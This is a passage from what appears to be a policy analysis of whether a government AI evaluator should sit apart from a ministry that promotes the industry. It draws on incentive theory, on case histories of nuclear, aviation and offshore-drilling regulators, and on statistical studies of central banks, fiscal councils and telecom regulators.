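With no reward for promotion, the formula gives b = −2/3, which is impossible, so the staff do no promotion and the equation for rigour gives a = 1. With rigour at 1, promotion is worthwhile only if its reward exceeds a/2 = 1/2 per unit, so any smaller reward leaves their behaviour unchanged. At the other end of the table, where *p* is 2, the staff do 2 units of promotion. At that level, rigour is worthwhile only if it earns more than b/2 = 1 per unit. It earns exactly 1, so they do none. If *p* rises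 further, rigour stays at zero and promotion equals *p*.

Rigour disappears in this example even though the reward for it never changes. The parent could truthfully say it values testing as much as ever. Total effort doubles over the same range, so a minister who judged the evaluator only by how busy it was would think it was doing better.

The parent could protect rigour by rewarding it more. When *p* is 1, raising that reward from 1 to 1.25 brings *a* back to 1. But to reward rigour the parent must be able to recognise it, which is hard. Anyone can count signed agreements and completed evaluations, whereas a danger that the testers missed stays invisible until it causes harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when a task cannot be measured and competes with one that can, the only way to encourage it is to reduce the reward for the other. In the extreme case, the best contract is a fixed wage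 with no incentives, which works because people will do some good work for its own sake. An employer can also forbid the competing task, or give the hard-to-measure tasks to one worker and the easily measured ones to another. The theoretical case for a separate evaluator applies that last remedy to government.

Biber uses the same model to explain why agencies neglect a hard-to-measure goal when it conflicts with one that is easier to measure. This can happen without capture, in which an agency serves the firms it oversees, and even if officials share the legislature's aims.

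The US Forest Service is Biber's main case. From 1960 the law required it to manage the national forests for recreation, grazing, timber, water and wildlife, but for years afterwards it concentrated on timber. Timber is easy to count, and the service judged its field staff by whether they met their quotas. Timber sales funded part of its budget, and many members of the congressional subcommittees that set the rest came from timber-producing areas. Biber finds no bad faith. The case is good evidence that measurement and money can influence an agency's priorities, although it can't show how much each contributed, because foresters had already been trained to think about timber.

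Carrigan's statistics fit the model less well. He used the White House budget office's ratings of nearly all federal programmes between 2002 and 2008 to compare how far 144 agencies met their goals. The 38 regulators that also had other functions averaged 47.9 out of 100, against 56.9 for the remaining agencies. The gap was similar, at 9.5 points, after he controlled for funding and for either an agency's political leaning or its department. Controlling for political leaning matters because the Bush administration's ratings favoured conservative agencies.

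These regulators scored about equally badly on both tasks, with averages of 49.0 for regulation and 48.2 for everything else. If they had been moving effort from one task to the other, they should have done well on the favoured task. The result looks more like a general loss of performance than a transfer of effort, although different agencies may have favoured different tasks, which the averages would not show.

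### Why an unfocused mission weakens effort

*The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) offers one explanation for why adding missions can hurt performance on all of them. In its model, officials work hard partly to build a reputation that will help their careers. If an agency has one mission, future employers can infer something about the officials' talent from good results. With several missions, outsiders can't easily tell talent from luck, so officials have less reason to make an effort on any of them.

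The problem gets worse when outsiders are unsure which missions an agency is pursuing, which Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole call fuzzy missions. Suppose an AI evaluator publishes a short, mild report on a new model. If everyone knows that the evaluator's only job is to find flaws, readers can learn something from the report about the model or the testers' skill. If the evaluator may also have been trying to stay on good terms with the developer, readers learn little about either, and a gifted tester gains less by being thorough.

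In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson reached a similar conclusion from case studies. He argued that agencies with many different tasks rarely develop a sense of mission, and that those that try do few things well. A shared mission helps staff decide what to do in situations that no rule covers. AI testers often face such situations, for example when a model behaves in a way they did not plan for.

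Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole also conclude that agencies with several missions receive less autonomy. This complicates the argument for separation, which treats independence as the cause of a clear mandate. A clear mandate may also lead to independence, if politicians give more freedom to bodies whose purpose they understand. In that case, a government could first clarify the mandate of an evaluator inside a ministry and grant it more independence later.

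### Whether anyone leaves the criteria vague on purpose

The premise that competing goals produce vague criteria has some support. Chun and Rainey's link between competing demands and ambiguity is consistent with it, as is Biber's account of the Forest Service. Until 2000, the agency's planning rules required a specific figure for timber sales but required only "viable populations" of wild animals, so the vaguer criterion applied to wildlife, the goal that was losing.

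INSEAD Knowledge's *Can managers who wear many hats be trusted*, an article mainly about companies, argues that managers with several goals can distort their results when assessment methods are ambiguous, either out of honest confusion or to protect themselves. One suggested remedy is to state each goal's relative importance as a percentage.

None of this shows intent, however, because there are two possible innocent explanations. First, some things are hard to measure. Biologists struggled to count rare animals regardless of what the Forest Service wanted, and there is still no settled way to measure how much an AI model helps an amateur make a weapon. Second, some goals, such as preserving scenery, involve value judgments that are hard to define exactly. An AI evaluator would face the same difficulties even in a perfectly independent agency.

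The size of the effect is also uncertain. Carrigan used a survey that asked federal employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals and priorities. About 29% of employees at regulators with other functions strongly agreed that they did, compared with about 32% elsewhere. This difference explained part of the gap in performance, but a substantial gap remained after he controlled for it, so something other than confusion about goals also contributed to these agencies' weaker performance.

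Comparing an AI evaluator's criteria across the models and risks it covers would directly test whether vague criteria come from immature science or from its parent body. Immature science can't be the explanation if the evaluator sets exact thresholds for foreign models but loose ones for domestic models, or is precise about every risk except those that would embarrass its parent. If the criteria are equally loose everywhere, the parent is probably not to blame.

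### Whether separation removes the pressure

If a government moves the evaluator out of the ministry responsible for growth, it still wants growth, so the conflict moves up to the cabinet, where one minister presents the evaluator's findings and another presents the industry's objections. Biber gives the example of public land, where separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation in the same forest would need another agency to settle their disputes, and that agency would face the same conflict.

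Moving the conflict from inside one department to between two bodies may still be worthwhile. Within a department, officials can soften a finding before anyone else sees it, so decision-makers never learn what they are giving up. When the evaluator is a separate body, the finding stays in its original form, and politicians who dislike its consequences have to overrule it. They may well do so, but the public can hold them responsible only if it learns of the finding, which depends on the evaluator's control over publication.

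A more serious objection is that the two tasks may help each other. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, both sets monetary policy and supervises banks. At a congressional hearing in 2010, after the financial crisis, its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, argued that supervising banks gave the Fed knowledge it needed as a central bank. Critics replied that monetary policy distracted it from supervision, and that it might be tempted to use monetary policy to protect struggling banks and hide its own supervisory mistakes. Congress left most supervision with the Fed but gave consumer protection to a new bureau with that single purpose. The bureau remained formally part of the Fed but was led by its own presidential appointee.

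The multitask model can represent this objection if the last term in the cost of effort changes sign to −ab/2, so that doing one task makes the other easier. The equations become 1 = a − b/2 and p = b − a/2, and raising the reward for promotion from 0 to 1 now increases rigour from 4/3 to 2. The effect of rewarding promotion therefore depends on whether promotion and testing are substitutes or complements. For AI evaluators they are probably both. Staff who help companies to write standards learn about new models early and know whom to ask for access, which makes testing easier. Publishing a damaging result then puts those relationships at risk. Because the benefits arise mostly before a test and the conflict mostly afterwards, the model suggests that evaluators should stay in close contact with industry while planning tests but give promotional staff no say over the findings.

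Carrigan concludes that separating groups within a regulator can reduce confusion about goals but makes it harder for those groups to coordinate. Combining functions can therefore be better when the tasks need a lot of coordination, even though regulators with several functions do worse on average. That average is a poor guide to what would happen if a government split a particular agency.

Michael Ting's *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (2002) analyses how a single political principal should allocate tasks among agencies. As Carrigan summarises the result, dividing tasks makes agencies more transparent and leaves them less room to depart from politicians' preferences. Dividing tasks is therefore less useful when an agency already shares those preferences, and savings from coordination are then more likely to justify combining them. Tighter political control over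 an evaluator helps a legislature to see whether testers are doing their job, but ministers who dislike the testers' findings could use it too. An evaluator that is separated from other tasks therefore also needs legal protections.

The last objection is that a body with one goal may ignore the costs of pursuing it. American agencies that built roads and dams paid so little attention to environmental damage that Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970. The act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. By 2002 they were producing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year. Biber thinks the act's most important effect may have been on staffing, because agencies had to hire biologists and other specialists who saw the agencies' work differently. In the Forest Service, a more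 varied workforce had changed attitudes by the 1990s without the service being split up, so separation is evidently not the only way to get a neglected goal more attention.

An AI evaluator whose only duty is to find dangers might overstate them, which is the opposite of the mistake a captured evaluator would make. If its reputation depended on the number of alarming results, its staff would have reason to choose tests that produce them, and a false alarm could delay a useful medical or security tool. The damage would be smaller than with a regulator, because the evaluator can't block a release. But where ministers have set no limit of their own, an alarming report may have much the same effect as blocking it. A good mandate would therefore make accuracy the goal and require the evaluator to record both the dangers it missed and its false alarms.

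## Safety regulators inside and outside the ministries that promoted their industries

Governments tried separating regulators from promoters long before anyone evaluated AI models. In four cases, an American or Japanese safety regulator also had to promote its industry or collect money from it, and politicians removed the second duty after a disaster or a loss of public trust. These regulators could stop a reactor, aircraft or oil rig from operating, a power AI evaluators lack. But like AI evaluators, they had to judge technical evidence that came largely from the companies.

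### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the new industry and licensing its reactors. These two roles came into conflict over emergency cooling. If a reactor loses its normal cooling water, a backup system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped before it reached the core. The AEC issued interim criteria in 1971 that let licensing continue. At public hearings in 1972, scientists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the criteria were strict enough. The AEC division that developed new reactors also controlled most of the money for safety research, so the regulators could not easily commission the experiments they needed.

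At the end of 1973 the AEC lowered the maximum permitted temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Both limits were clear, but critics objected to the level of the first and the evidence behind it. The case therefore suggests that a competing objective can bias a threshold, but not that it makes criteria vague.

Carrigan attributes the AEC's breakup, which no accident forced, to years of mounting allegations that the commission's rules were too weak to prevent a meltdown. In the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, Congress found that separating licensing and regulation from the AEC's other functions was in the public interest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate energy research agency opened in January 1975, as Wellock and Boyle recount in *Atomic Fission* (2025), an official history. The research agency became part of the new Department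 of Energy in 1977.

Four years after the split, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power. The NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and rules. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, and that the NRC was too preoccupied with licensing plants to put safety first.

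A president can also bring promotion back into a regulator without merging agencies. In May 2025 President Trump signed *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), an executive order published in the Federal Register. He told the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions, according to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). He also pressed it to consider economic and national-security benefits alongside safety, and set a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. In June 2025 he dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said Trump had given no cause.

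The NRC has become faster. In March 2026 it finalised its first new reactor licensing framework in decades, about 21 months before Congress's deadline. *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, credits the order for this, and that he has defended the agency's autonomy while arguing that rising demand for power requires quicker licensing.

In July 2026 the NRC also proposed replacing the requirement that operators keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with defined dose thresholds. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats asked for the scientific basis of the change and for baseline data for measuring its effects. A fixed threshold is clearer than a duty to do whatever is reasonable, but the pressure for it came from a president who wants more reactors, so clear criteria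 do not by themselves show that a regulator is independent.

Meanwhile, the NRC will have fewer people to question its decisions. A rule published in November 2026 will narrow the role of its advisory committee of reactor-safety experts from February, unless the rule receives significant objections. The committee would lose its regular reviews of safety research and its authority to recommend new rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The NRC also lost about 500 staff on net between July 2024 and June 2026, according to *Nuclear Power*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. Most of the departures were voluntary retirements, and the agency had trouble keeping staff before the order. But the White House has proposed cutting another 196 posts.

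The Department of Energy, which succeeded the AEC's research and promotional arm, has also regained some influence over the evidence the NRC reviews. Reactor companies can now reuse data from demonstration projects run by that department or the Department of Defense. The NRC says it will still review every application independently, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. But at a Senate hearing in May, Nieh said the NRC would not repeat the Energy Department's fuel tests, and he did not directly answer how it would assess whether the data were valid, as FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that a year or two of operation can't show whether any of these changes has raised the risk.

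### Japan's nuclear regulator

From 2001, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station and cut off its electricity, and three reactors melted down.

The Japanese parliament set up an independent inquiry, which reported in July 2012 and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the operator, TEPCO. Since 2006, NISA and TEPCO had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but gave the company no specific instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, American regulators had ordered nuclear plants to prepare for losing large parts of their equipment. NISA learned of these measures but did not pass them on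 to TEPCO. The inquiry thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

The inquiry also found that in the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government from outside the trade ministry, had considered whether plants should prepare for a long power cut. The commission decided they need not, and asked the power companies to write the justification. Being outside the trade ministry had evidently not made it independent of the industry.

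In August 2011, the government announced a plan to merge NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission into an agency under the Environment Ministry. Parliament instead created a more independent body, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012. It is attached to the Environment Ministry, but its five commissioners exercise their powers independently, and the prime minister needs parliament's consent to appoint them. The law also restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, since an official who expects to go back to the trade ministry has a reason not to offend it.

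The new authority has been much stricter. It issued new safety standards in 2013 and required existing plants to meet them before restarting. In November 2024 it formally rejected a restart for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under a reactor at Tsuruga. But it also gained powers and standards that NISA had lacked, so separation from the ministry doesn't fully explain the added strictness.

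The pressure on Japan's nuclear regulator continued. In 2023 parliament moved the limit on reactors' operating lives out of the nuclear safety law and into an electricity law that the trade ministry administers. Since June 2025, the trade minister has been able to let reactors run beyond 60 years by discounting some of the time they spent shut down. The regulator still has to approve the condition of each ageing reactor. One of its commissioners, Akira Ishiwatari, voted against the change, objecting that no new scientific finding had prompted it. Commissioners were free to disagree in public, but the government could still remove decisions from the regulator's remit.

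### The Federal Aviation Administration

A 1958 law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a fire in the cargo hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Accident investigators had recommended smoke detectors for that type of hold, but the FAA had declined to require them because it judged that the costs outweighed the benefits. The investigators later listed this decision among the causes of the crash.

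That autumn Congress passed the Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996. It made safety and security the FAA's highest priorities and deleted "promoting" from the agency's aims, but kept "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics". The legislators who negotiated the final text said they wanted to address public perceptions of a conflict and did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions. This separation was much weaker than Japan's, since nobody moved to a different agency and the FAA kept working with manufacturers as before.

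In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX under a system of delegation, in which employees paid by Boeing did much of the checking on the agency's behalf.

The House transportation committee's inquiry, which reported in September 2020, showed how this affected the assessment of MCAS. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed presenting the program as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful, but the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements did not learn of the change. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled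 their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It issued a warning to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The agency had enough information to act more strictly, so a lack of evidence from Boeing can't explain the whole failure.

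A law passed in December 2020 required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and prohibited managers from interfering with their work. The FAA still delegates checks to these employees because it has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft itself. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing's production. Since late September 2025, it has again let Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for new aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

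### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS) sold companies leases for offshore drilling, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules on the same companies. Inspectors at its office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, accepted meals, tickets to sporting events, and hunting and fishing trips from the industry until 2007, according to official investigators. Some of the agency's scientists complained that managers routinely overruled their warnings about environmental risks.

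On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and roughly 4.9 million barrels of oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico. Within a month Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the Minerals Management Service (MMS) because its missions conflicted. By October 2011 separate offices collected revenue, managed leasing and enforced safety.

The government has now put the last two back together. On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order creating the Marine Minerals Administration, as Stevenson reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026). The department expects better coordination of leasing, permits and inspections, and has promised to keep all existing protections, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Streamline Offshore Management in Regulator Overhaul* (2026). Two days before the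 signing, Democrats asked Congress's auditors to investigate whether the merger would remove the "firewall" between development and safety. E&E News' *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026) adds that the administration wants to cut the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%. The new agency is also taking on a larger leasing programme, according to Northey and Stevenson's *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (2026). If safety gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether the merger or the loss of staff caused it.

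### Carrigan's reading of the offshore case

Carrigan, whose 2012 thesis became a book in 2017, disputes the usual explanation that the MMS failed because collecting revenue made it reluctant to restrict production. He argues that the agency's revenue and safety staff barely worked together. In 2008, 56% of its accounting and budget staff were in Colorado and fewer than 1% in Louisiana, compared with 5% and 69% of its engineers and investigators. The safety staff also made tax collection harder by not passing on production data that the auditors needed.

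He also argues that if the agency had sacrificed safety for revenue, it should have been good at collecting revenue. But most of the complaints from Congress were about revenue. Between 1986 and 2009, Congress's auditors published 34 reports mainly about revenue and only seven mainly about offshore energy.

Another common criticism was that Congress let MMS keep some of the rent from its leases. Carrigan points out that this rent came only from leases not yet producing oil, so a regulator that wanted the money had a reason to refuse drilling permits. Congress also fixed the amount in advance.

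These arguments make it unlikely that inspectors went easy on companies to raise tax revenue, but they are less convincing as a defence of the joint agency. Congress may have been silent about offshore safety only because nobody was paying attention to it. MMS's budget for offshore regulation fell by 24% in real terms over the 15 years to 1997, while its revenue division's staff grew by almost half. Carrigan sees this as evidence that the two sides were rivals for money, not partners. If so, the safety side lost, perhaps partly because it shared an agency with a function that Congress cared more about.

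Carrigan takes the conflict between leasing and safety more seriously, because the same division of MMS handled both. The government had combined them deliberately. Two agencies had shared the work before 1982, which caused delays, duplicated effort and disputes over who was responsible. Combining them allowed one goal to displace the other, but in his view politics largely determined which one did. From the mid-1990s, presidents, Congress and the public wanted more domestic oil, and MMS adapted. President Obama and members of Congress generally praised the agency until the explosion, according to the Cato Institute's review of the book. If Carrigan is right, a separate safety bureau would have faced much of the same pressure.

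He does not claim that MMS regulated well. Oil spills were at historically low levels until the agency's last year, but he warns that such a record can hide the risk of a rare and extreme accident. Similarly, a record of few incidents should not give an AI evaluator much reassurance if the harms it looks for are rare and severe.

### What happens across many agencies

Carrigan showed statistically that regulators with other functions met fewer of their goals, using scores for 1,062 federal programmes rather than a few disasters. The White House budget office had graded each programme on several dimensions, and he used only the grade for results, to avoid giving agencies credit for good plans. He then averaged the grades within each agency, giving more weight to programmes with more funding.

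| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other functions | 38 | 47.9 |

The agencies that only regulate did best, so regulation itself doesn't seem to lower the scores, although 11 agencies are too few to be sure. Combining several kinds of work didn't generally lower them either. Carrigan ran the same comparison for six other types of programme, such as grants, loans and research. Agencies that combined one of these with other work did significantly worse for only one type, services provided directly by federal employees.

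When Carrigan controlled for how well employees understood their agency's goals, the gap shrank only from 9.5 points to 8.2. When he also controlled for differences between departments, the gap remained, but employees' understanding no longer had a clear effect on performance. This counts against the claim that separation works mainly by making a mandate clearer. Carrigan suspects that difficulty coordinating the tasks explains some of the remaining gap.

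The scores have an obvious weakness for a study of independence, because an evaluator inside the president's own office assigned them. Under President Bush, the expected score was about 11 points higher for a typical conservative agency than for a typical liberal one, a larger difference than the whole effect of combining functions. That effect remained after Carrigan controlled for political leaning. The scores also measure whether agencies met their stated goals, not whether they prevented disasters.

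Governments don't assign functions to agencies at random. If they tend to combine tasks that are closely connected and difficult, the agencies given those tasks would score badly under any structure. Christopher Carrigan therefore advises governments to resist the urge to reorganise an agency after a disaster (*Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation*, Policy Perspectives, 2018).

### Choosing cases by their disasters

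The four cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often joint regulators succeed. Suppose a country has 100 safety regulators, 80 of which also promote their industries, and each has a 5% chance of a disaster whatever its structure. On average, four disasters will happen under joint regulators and one under a separate regulator. Anyone who studied only the disasters would find that 80% happened under joint regulators and might blame the joint structure, even though it made no difference. A fair test would also include joint regulators that had no disaster, but inquiries rarely look at those.

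It is also easy to exaggerate the importance of what investigators find. After the spill, many critics took the gifts that investigators documented at the Lake Charles office as evidence of MMS's part in the disaster. Nobody knows how unusual such behaviour was, because nobody has searched regulators with clean records in the same way.

The regulators' later records support separation less clearly than the reforms suggest. The worst American nuclear power accident happened after safety regulation had moved from the AEC to the separate NRC, and the 737 MAX crashes came more than 20 years after Congress told the FAA to put safety first. Removing a promotional duty is therefore not enough to prevent such accidents. This does not show that the reforms failed, since both regulators might have done worse without the changes.

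The inquiries can show how a particular decision went wrong. In each of these cases, the regulator depended on developers or operators for safety information or analysis, a problem that a change of ministry would not have fixed. The AEC's regulators depended on the agency's own reactor developers for safety research, Japan's safety commission asked the power companies to write its reasoning, and the FAA relied on Boeing's employees to tell it what MCAS did. AI evaluators are in a similar position when a developer decides which version of a model they may test and what they learn about its safeguards.

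## Studies of independence and performance across countries

Unlike studies of regulators that failed, statistical comparisons across countries also cover bodies with good records. Their weakness is that governments don't grant independence at random. Most of this research concerns central banks, though the work of budget forecasters most resembles AI testing.

### Central banks

A government can't easily promise low inflation, for the same reason that it can't easily promise telephone companies stable rules. If people expect it to cut interest rates before an election, they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets more inflation without extra jobs. Letting officials who don't face elections set interest rates should therefore lower inflation.

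Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared inflation from 1955 to 1988 with scores for central banks' legal independence in 16 OECD countries. Where politicians controlled the central bank, inflation was higher and more variable. Political control made little difference to growth, unemployment or real interest rates. The sample was small, but many researchers have since run similar tests. Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, pooled 59 studies and found publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published, but also a genuine effect on inflation. Iwasaki and Uegaki (2015), in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation in Transition Economies*, combined 282 estimates and found the same relationship in formerly communist countries and elsewhere. More recent estimates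 for developing countries suggest that greater legal independence lowers inflation by 1 to 6 percentage points on average, and by more in those that are more democratic.

The main doubt about studies linking central bank independence to low inflation is whether independence is the underlying cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* objects that it may be only the proximate one. Voters who hate inflation may elect politicians who make the central bank independent, but those voters would have punished politicians for rising prices anyway. The report also criticises samples that mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates, because a central bank that has to defend a fixed rate has little freedom to set policy, even if it is legally independent.

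Central banking is the easiest field in which to find an effect of independence on performance. Inflation is a single number that a statistical office publishes regularly, and the central bank controls a powerful instrument for changing it. In the 1990s, New Zealand's government set precise goals for its central bank in a contract and let the bank choose its methods. An AI evaluator has no comparable number to aim at, and it reports on risks that other people control. The central bank studies therefore suggest that independence helps a body do a job that is already clear, but they can't show that it clarifies a vague mandate.

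### Budget forecasters

Governments have a reason to prefer optimistic growth forecasts, because expecting strong growth lets them put off raising taxes or cutting spending. Like AI testers, government forecasters make technical judgments under uncertainty for an employer that prefers one answer, and they have no power over the decisions that follow. But researchers can check a forecast against actual growth within a few years.

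Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, did this for 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, official forecasts were too optimistic about both the budget and the economy:

| Years ahead | Budget balance too high by (% of GDP) | Growth rate too high by (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

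American and British budget forecasts made three years ahead were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP. The two countries' actual deficits were roughly that size, so both governments kept predicting that their deficits would disappear. In 2001 the White House forecast budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped it persuade Congress to cut taxes. The outlook soon changed to a deficit of about the same size.

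The bias was larger in longer-range forecasts and when the economy was far above or below trend, which is when forecasters find it hardest to tell whether a change will last. Frankel concludes that uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. If the same is true of AI testing, a parent department's preferences will distort results most where the science is least settled, for instance in estimates of how much a model helps an amateur make a weapon.

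Euro countries had agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, but this did not make their forecasts more honest. For every 1% by which GDP was above its trend, their budget forecasts for two and three years ahead were too optimistic by a further 0.5% of GDP, compared with a little over 0.25% across all 33 countries. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most euro countries with deficits above the limit kept predicting, every year until the crisis of 2010, that they would soon be under it.

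A clear threshold makes independent measurement more important. The 3% limit was clear, but governments that measured their own compliance could meet it on paper by adjusting the forecast. Similarly, if a law delayed the release of any AI model that scored above a fixed level, a ministry that wanted the model on sale would have a reason to hope for a score just below it.

Frankel did not measure how independent the forecasters were, and his main evidence that independence helps is Chile, which in 2000 gave panels of outside experts the job of estimating the long-run trends behind its budget. Chile's forecasts were not too optimistic on average, even in booms. But the one-year forecasts he used for Chile go back to 1977, long before the panels existed, so the average can't show that the panels removed a bias. He also cites a 2000 study by Frendreis and Tatalovich, which found that the White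 House budget office forecast growth, inflation and unemployment less accurately than the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve did. All three forecast the same economy, so differences between countries can't explain the gap.

Political pressure can also make forecasts too pessimistic. Canada's government overestimated its deficits between 1994 and 2004, perhaps to avoid missing its balanced-budget target. An AI evaluator whose parent body fears being blamed for a disaster might similarly overstate a model's risks.

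### Independent fiscal councils

Since the financial crisis of 2007–08, many governments have set up fiscal councils, non-partisan bodies that check official forecasts and spending plans in public but can't change a budget. Of the public bodies in these studies, they are the most like an AI evaluator. In *Independent Fiscal Councils*, Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018) counted 39 at the end of 2016, two-thirds of them set up after 2007.

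To estimate their effect, Beetsma and colleagues used forecasts from 27 EU countries in a model of this form:

forecast error = country effect + year effect + α × strength of budget rules + β × council + other factors

The council variable is 1 if the country had a council in the previous year and 0 otherwise. The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, and the year effect removes shocks common to all of them. β therefore measures how a country's forecasts changed once it had a council, compared with other countries' forecasts over the same period.

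With a council, the typical error in forecasts of the primary balance (the budget before interest payments) was smaller by 1.1% of GDP. This is about two-thirds of the average error, so the effect is large if real. But with a standard error of 0.6, the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a reduction of 2.3% of GDP. The forecasts were also less optimistic by 0.7% of GDP, though this could easily be chance. Stronger budget rules were associated with more optimistic budget forecasts, which is consistent with Frankel's results.

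Councils had no clear effect on growth forecasts. Beetsma and colleagues suggest this is because banks and international bodies publish their own growth forecasts, so a government can't stray far from them. But a government has much better information about its own budget than anyone else does. If this explanation is right, a public AI evaluator adds less when it tests open-weight models, which any laboratory can check, than when it tests unreleased models that no other outsider has seen.

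The timing of the councils weakens the evidence. Most opened after the crisis, and a country in serious trouble may have made its worst forecasts just before it created a council, in which case its errors would have shrunk anyway. When the researchers allowed for governments' borrowing costs, which they could do for only 19 countries, the estimated effect fell from 1.1% to 0.7% of GDP. They looked for an instrument (something that influences whether a country has a council but does not otherwise affect its forecasts) and found none.

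The study also did not establish which features of a council mattered. It tested legal independence and protected budgets separately, and neither stood out. It is therefore better evidence for having a second body check the government's figures than for any particular legal protection.

### Telephone companies that the state owned

The clearest test of a competing objective comes from European telecommunications. In the late 1990s, new telephone companies had to pay the old national company a per-minute fee to connect calls to its customers. National regulators had the final say over this fee. Many governments still owned shares in the national company, which profited when the fee was high.

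Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, compared these fees in 15 EU countries from 1997 to 2003, with 101 observations in all. They gave each regulator up to one point for each of 12 features, such as fixed terms for its members and funding from outside the government's budget. The average score was about 6.5 and the average fee was 1.07 eurocents a minute. In their preferred version of the basic model, the advantage of a fully state-owned company over a fully private one was, in eurocents a minute:

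advantage = 1.757 − 0.199 × independence score

At a score of 5, the state-owned company could charge about 0.76 eurocents more than a private one. The advantage was just under half a eurocent at the average score, and it disappeared near a score of 9. Where the government had sold all its shares, the regulator's independence made no measurable difference to the fee.

This pattern fits the argument for separation, because independence had an effect mainly where the government stood to gain from a biased decision. It suggests that moving an AI evaluator out of a department that promotes the national industry would change its reports on domestic companies more than its reports on foreign ones.

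Edwards and Waverman worried that some unseen difference between countries might explain both the fees and the regulators' independence, so they replaced each independence score with a prediction based on whether it fell in the bottom, middle or top third. The results held, but this is a weak safeguard because the thirds come from the same scores. Fees also fell within countries as their regulators gained protections, which is more reassuring. Edwards and Waverman had no direct data on the cost of connecting a call, so they used the share of people living in cities as a substitute.

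### Competition authorities

The studies of central banks and telephone fees measured results, whereas Koop and Hanretty (2018), in *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*, tried to measure the quality of the work, which is closer to what one would want to know about an AI evaluator. They studied competition authorities, which police mergers and cartels, in 30 OECD countries between 2005 and 2014. They measured quality with the one-to-five-star ratings that Global Competition Review, a specialist publisher, awards each year after surveying lawyers and economists who deal with the authorities. They measured independence by coding 18 features of each authority's statute and weighting each feature by how well it separates more independent bodies from less independent ones. Gilardi's index, by comparison, weights its dimensions equally.

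An authority that was average in every respect had a 20% chance of four stars or more. Moving its independence into the top fifth of the sample raised this chance to just over 40%. This effect was larger than the effect of hiring 100 more staff, although half of the observations came from authorities with fewer than 100 staff. Wider legal powers helped about as much as independence. Authorities that specialised in competition policy did no better than those that also had other duties, which counts against the theory that a single mission improves performance.

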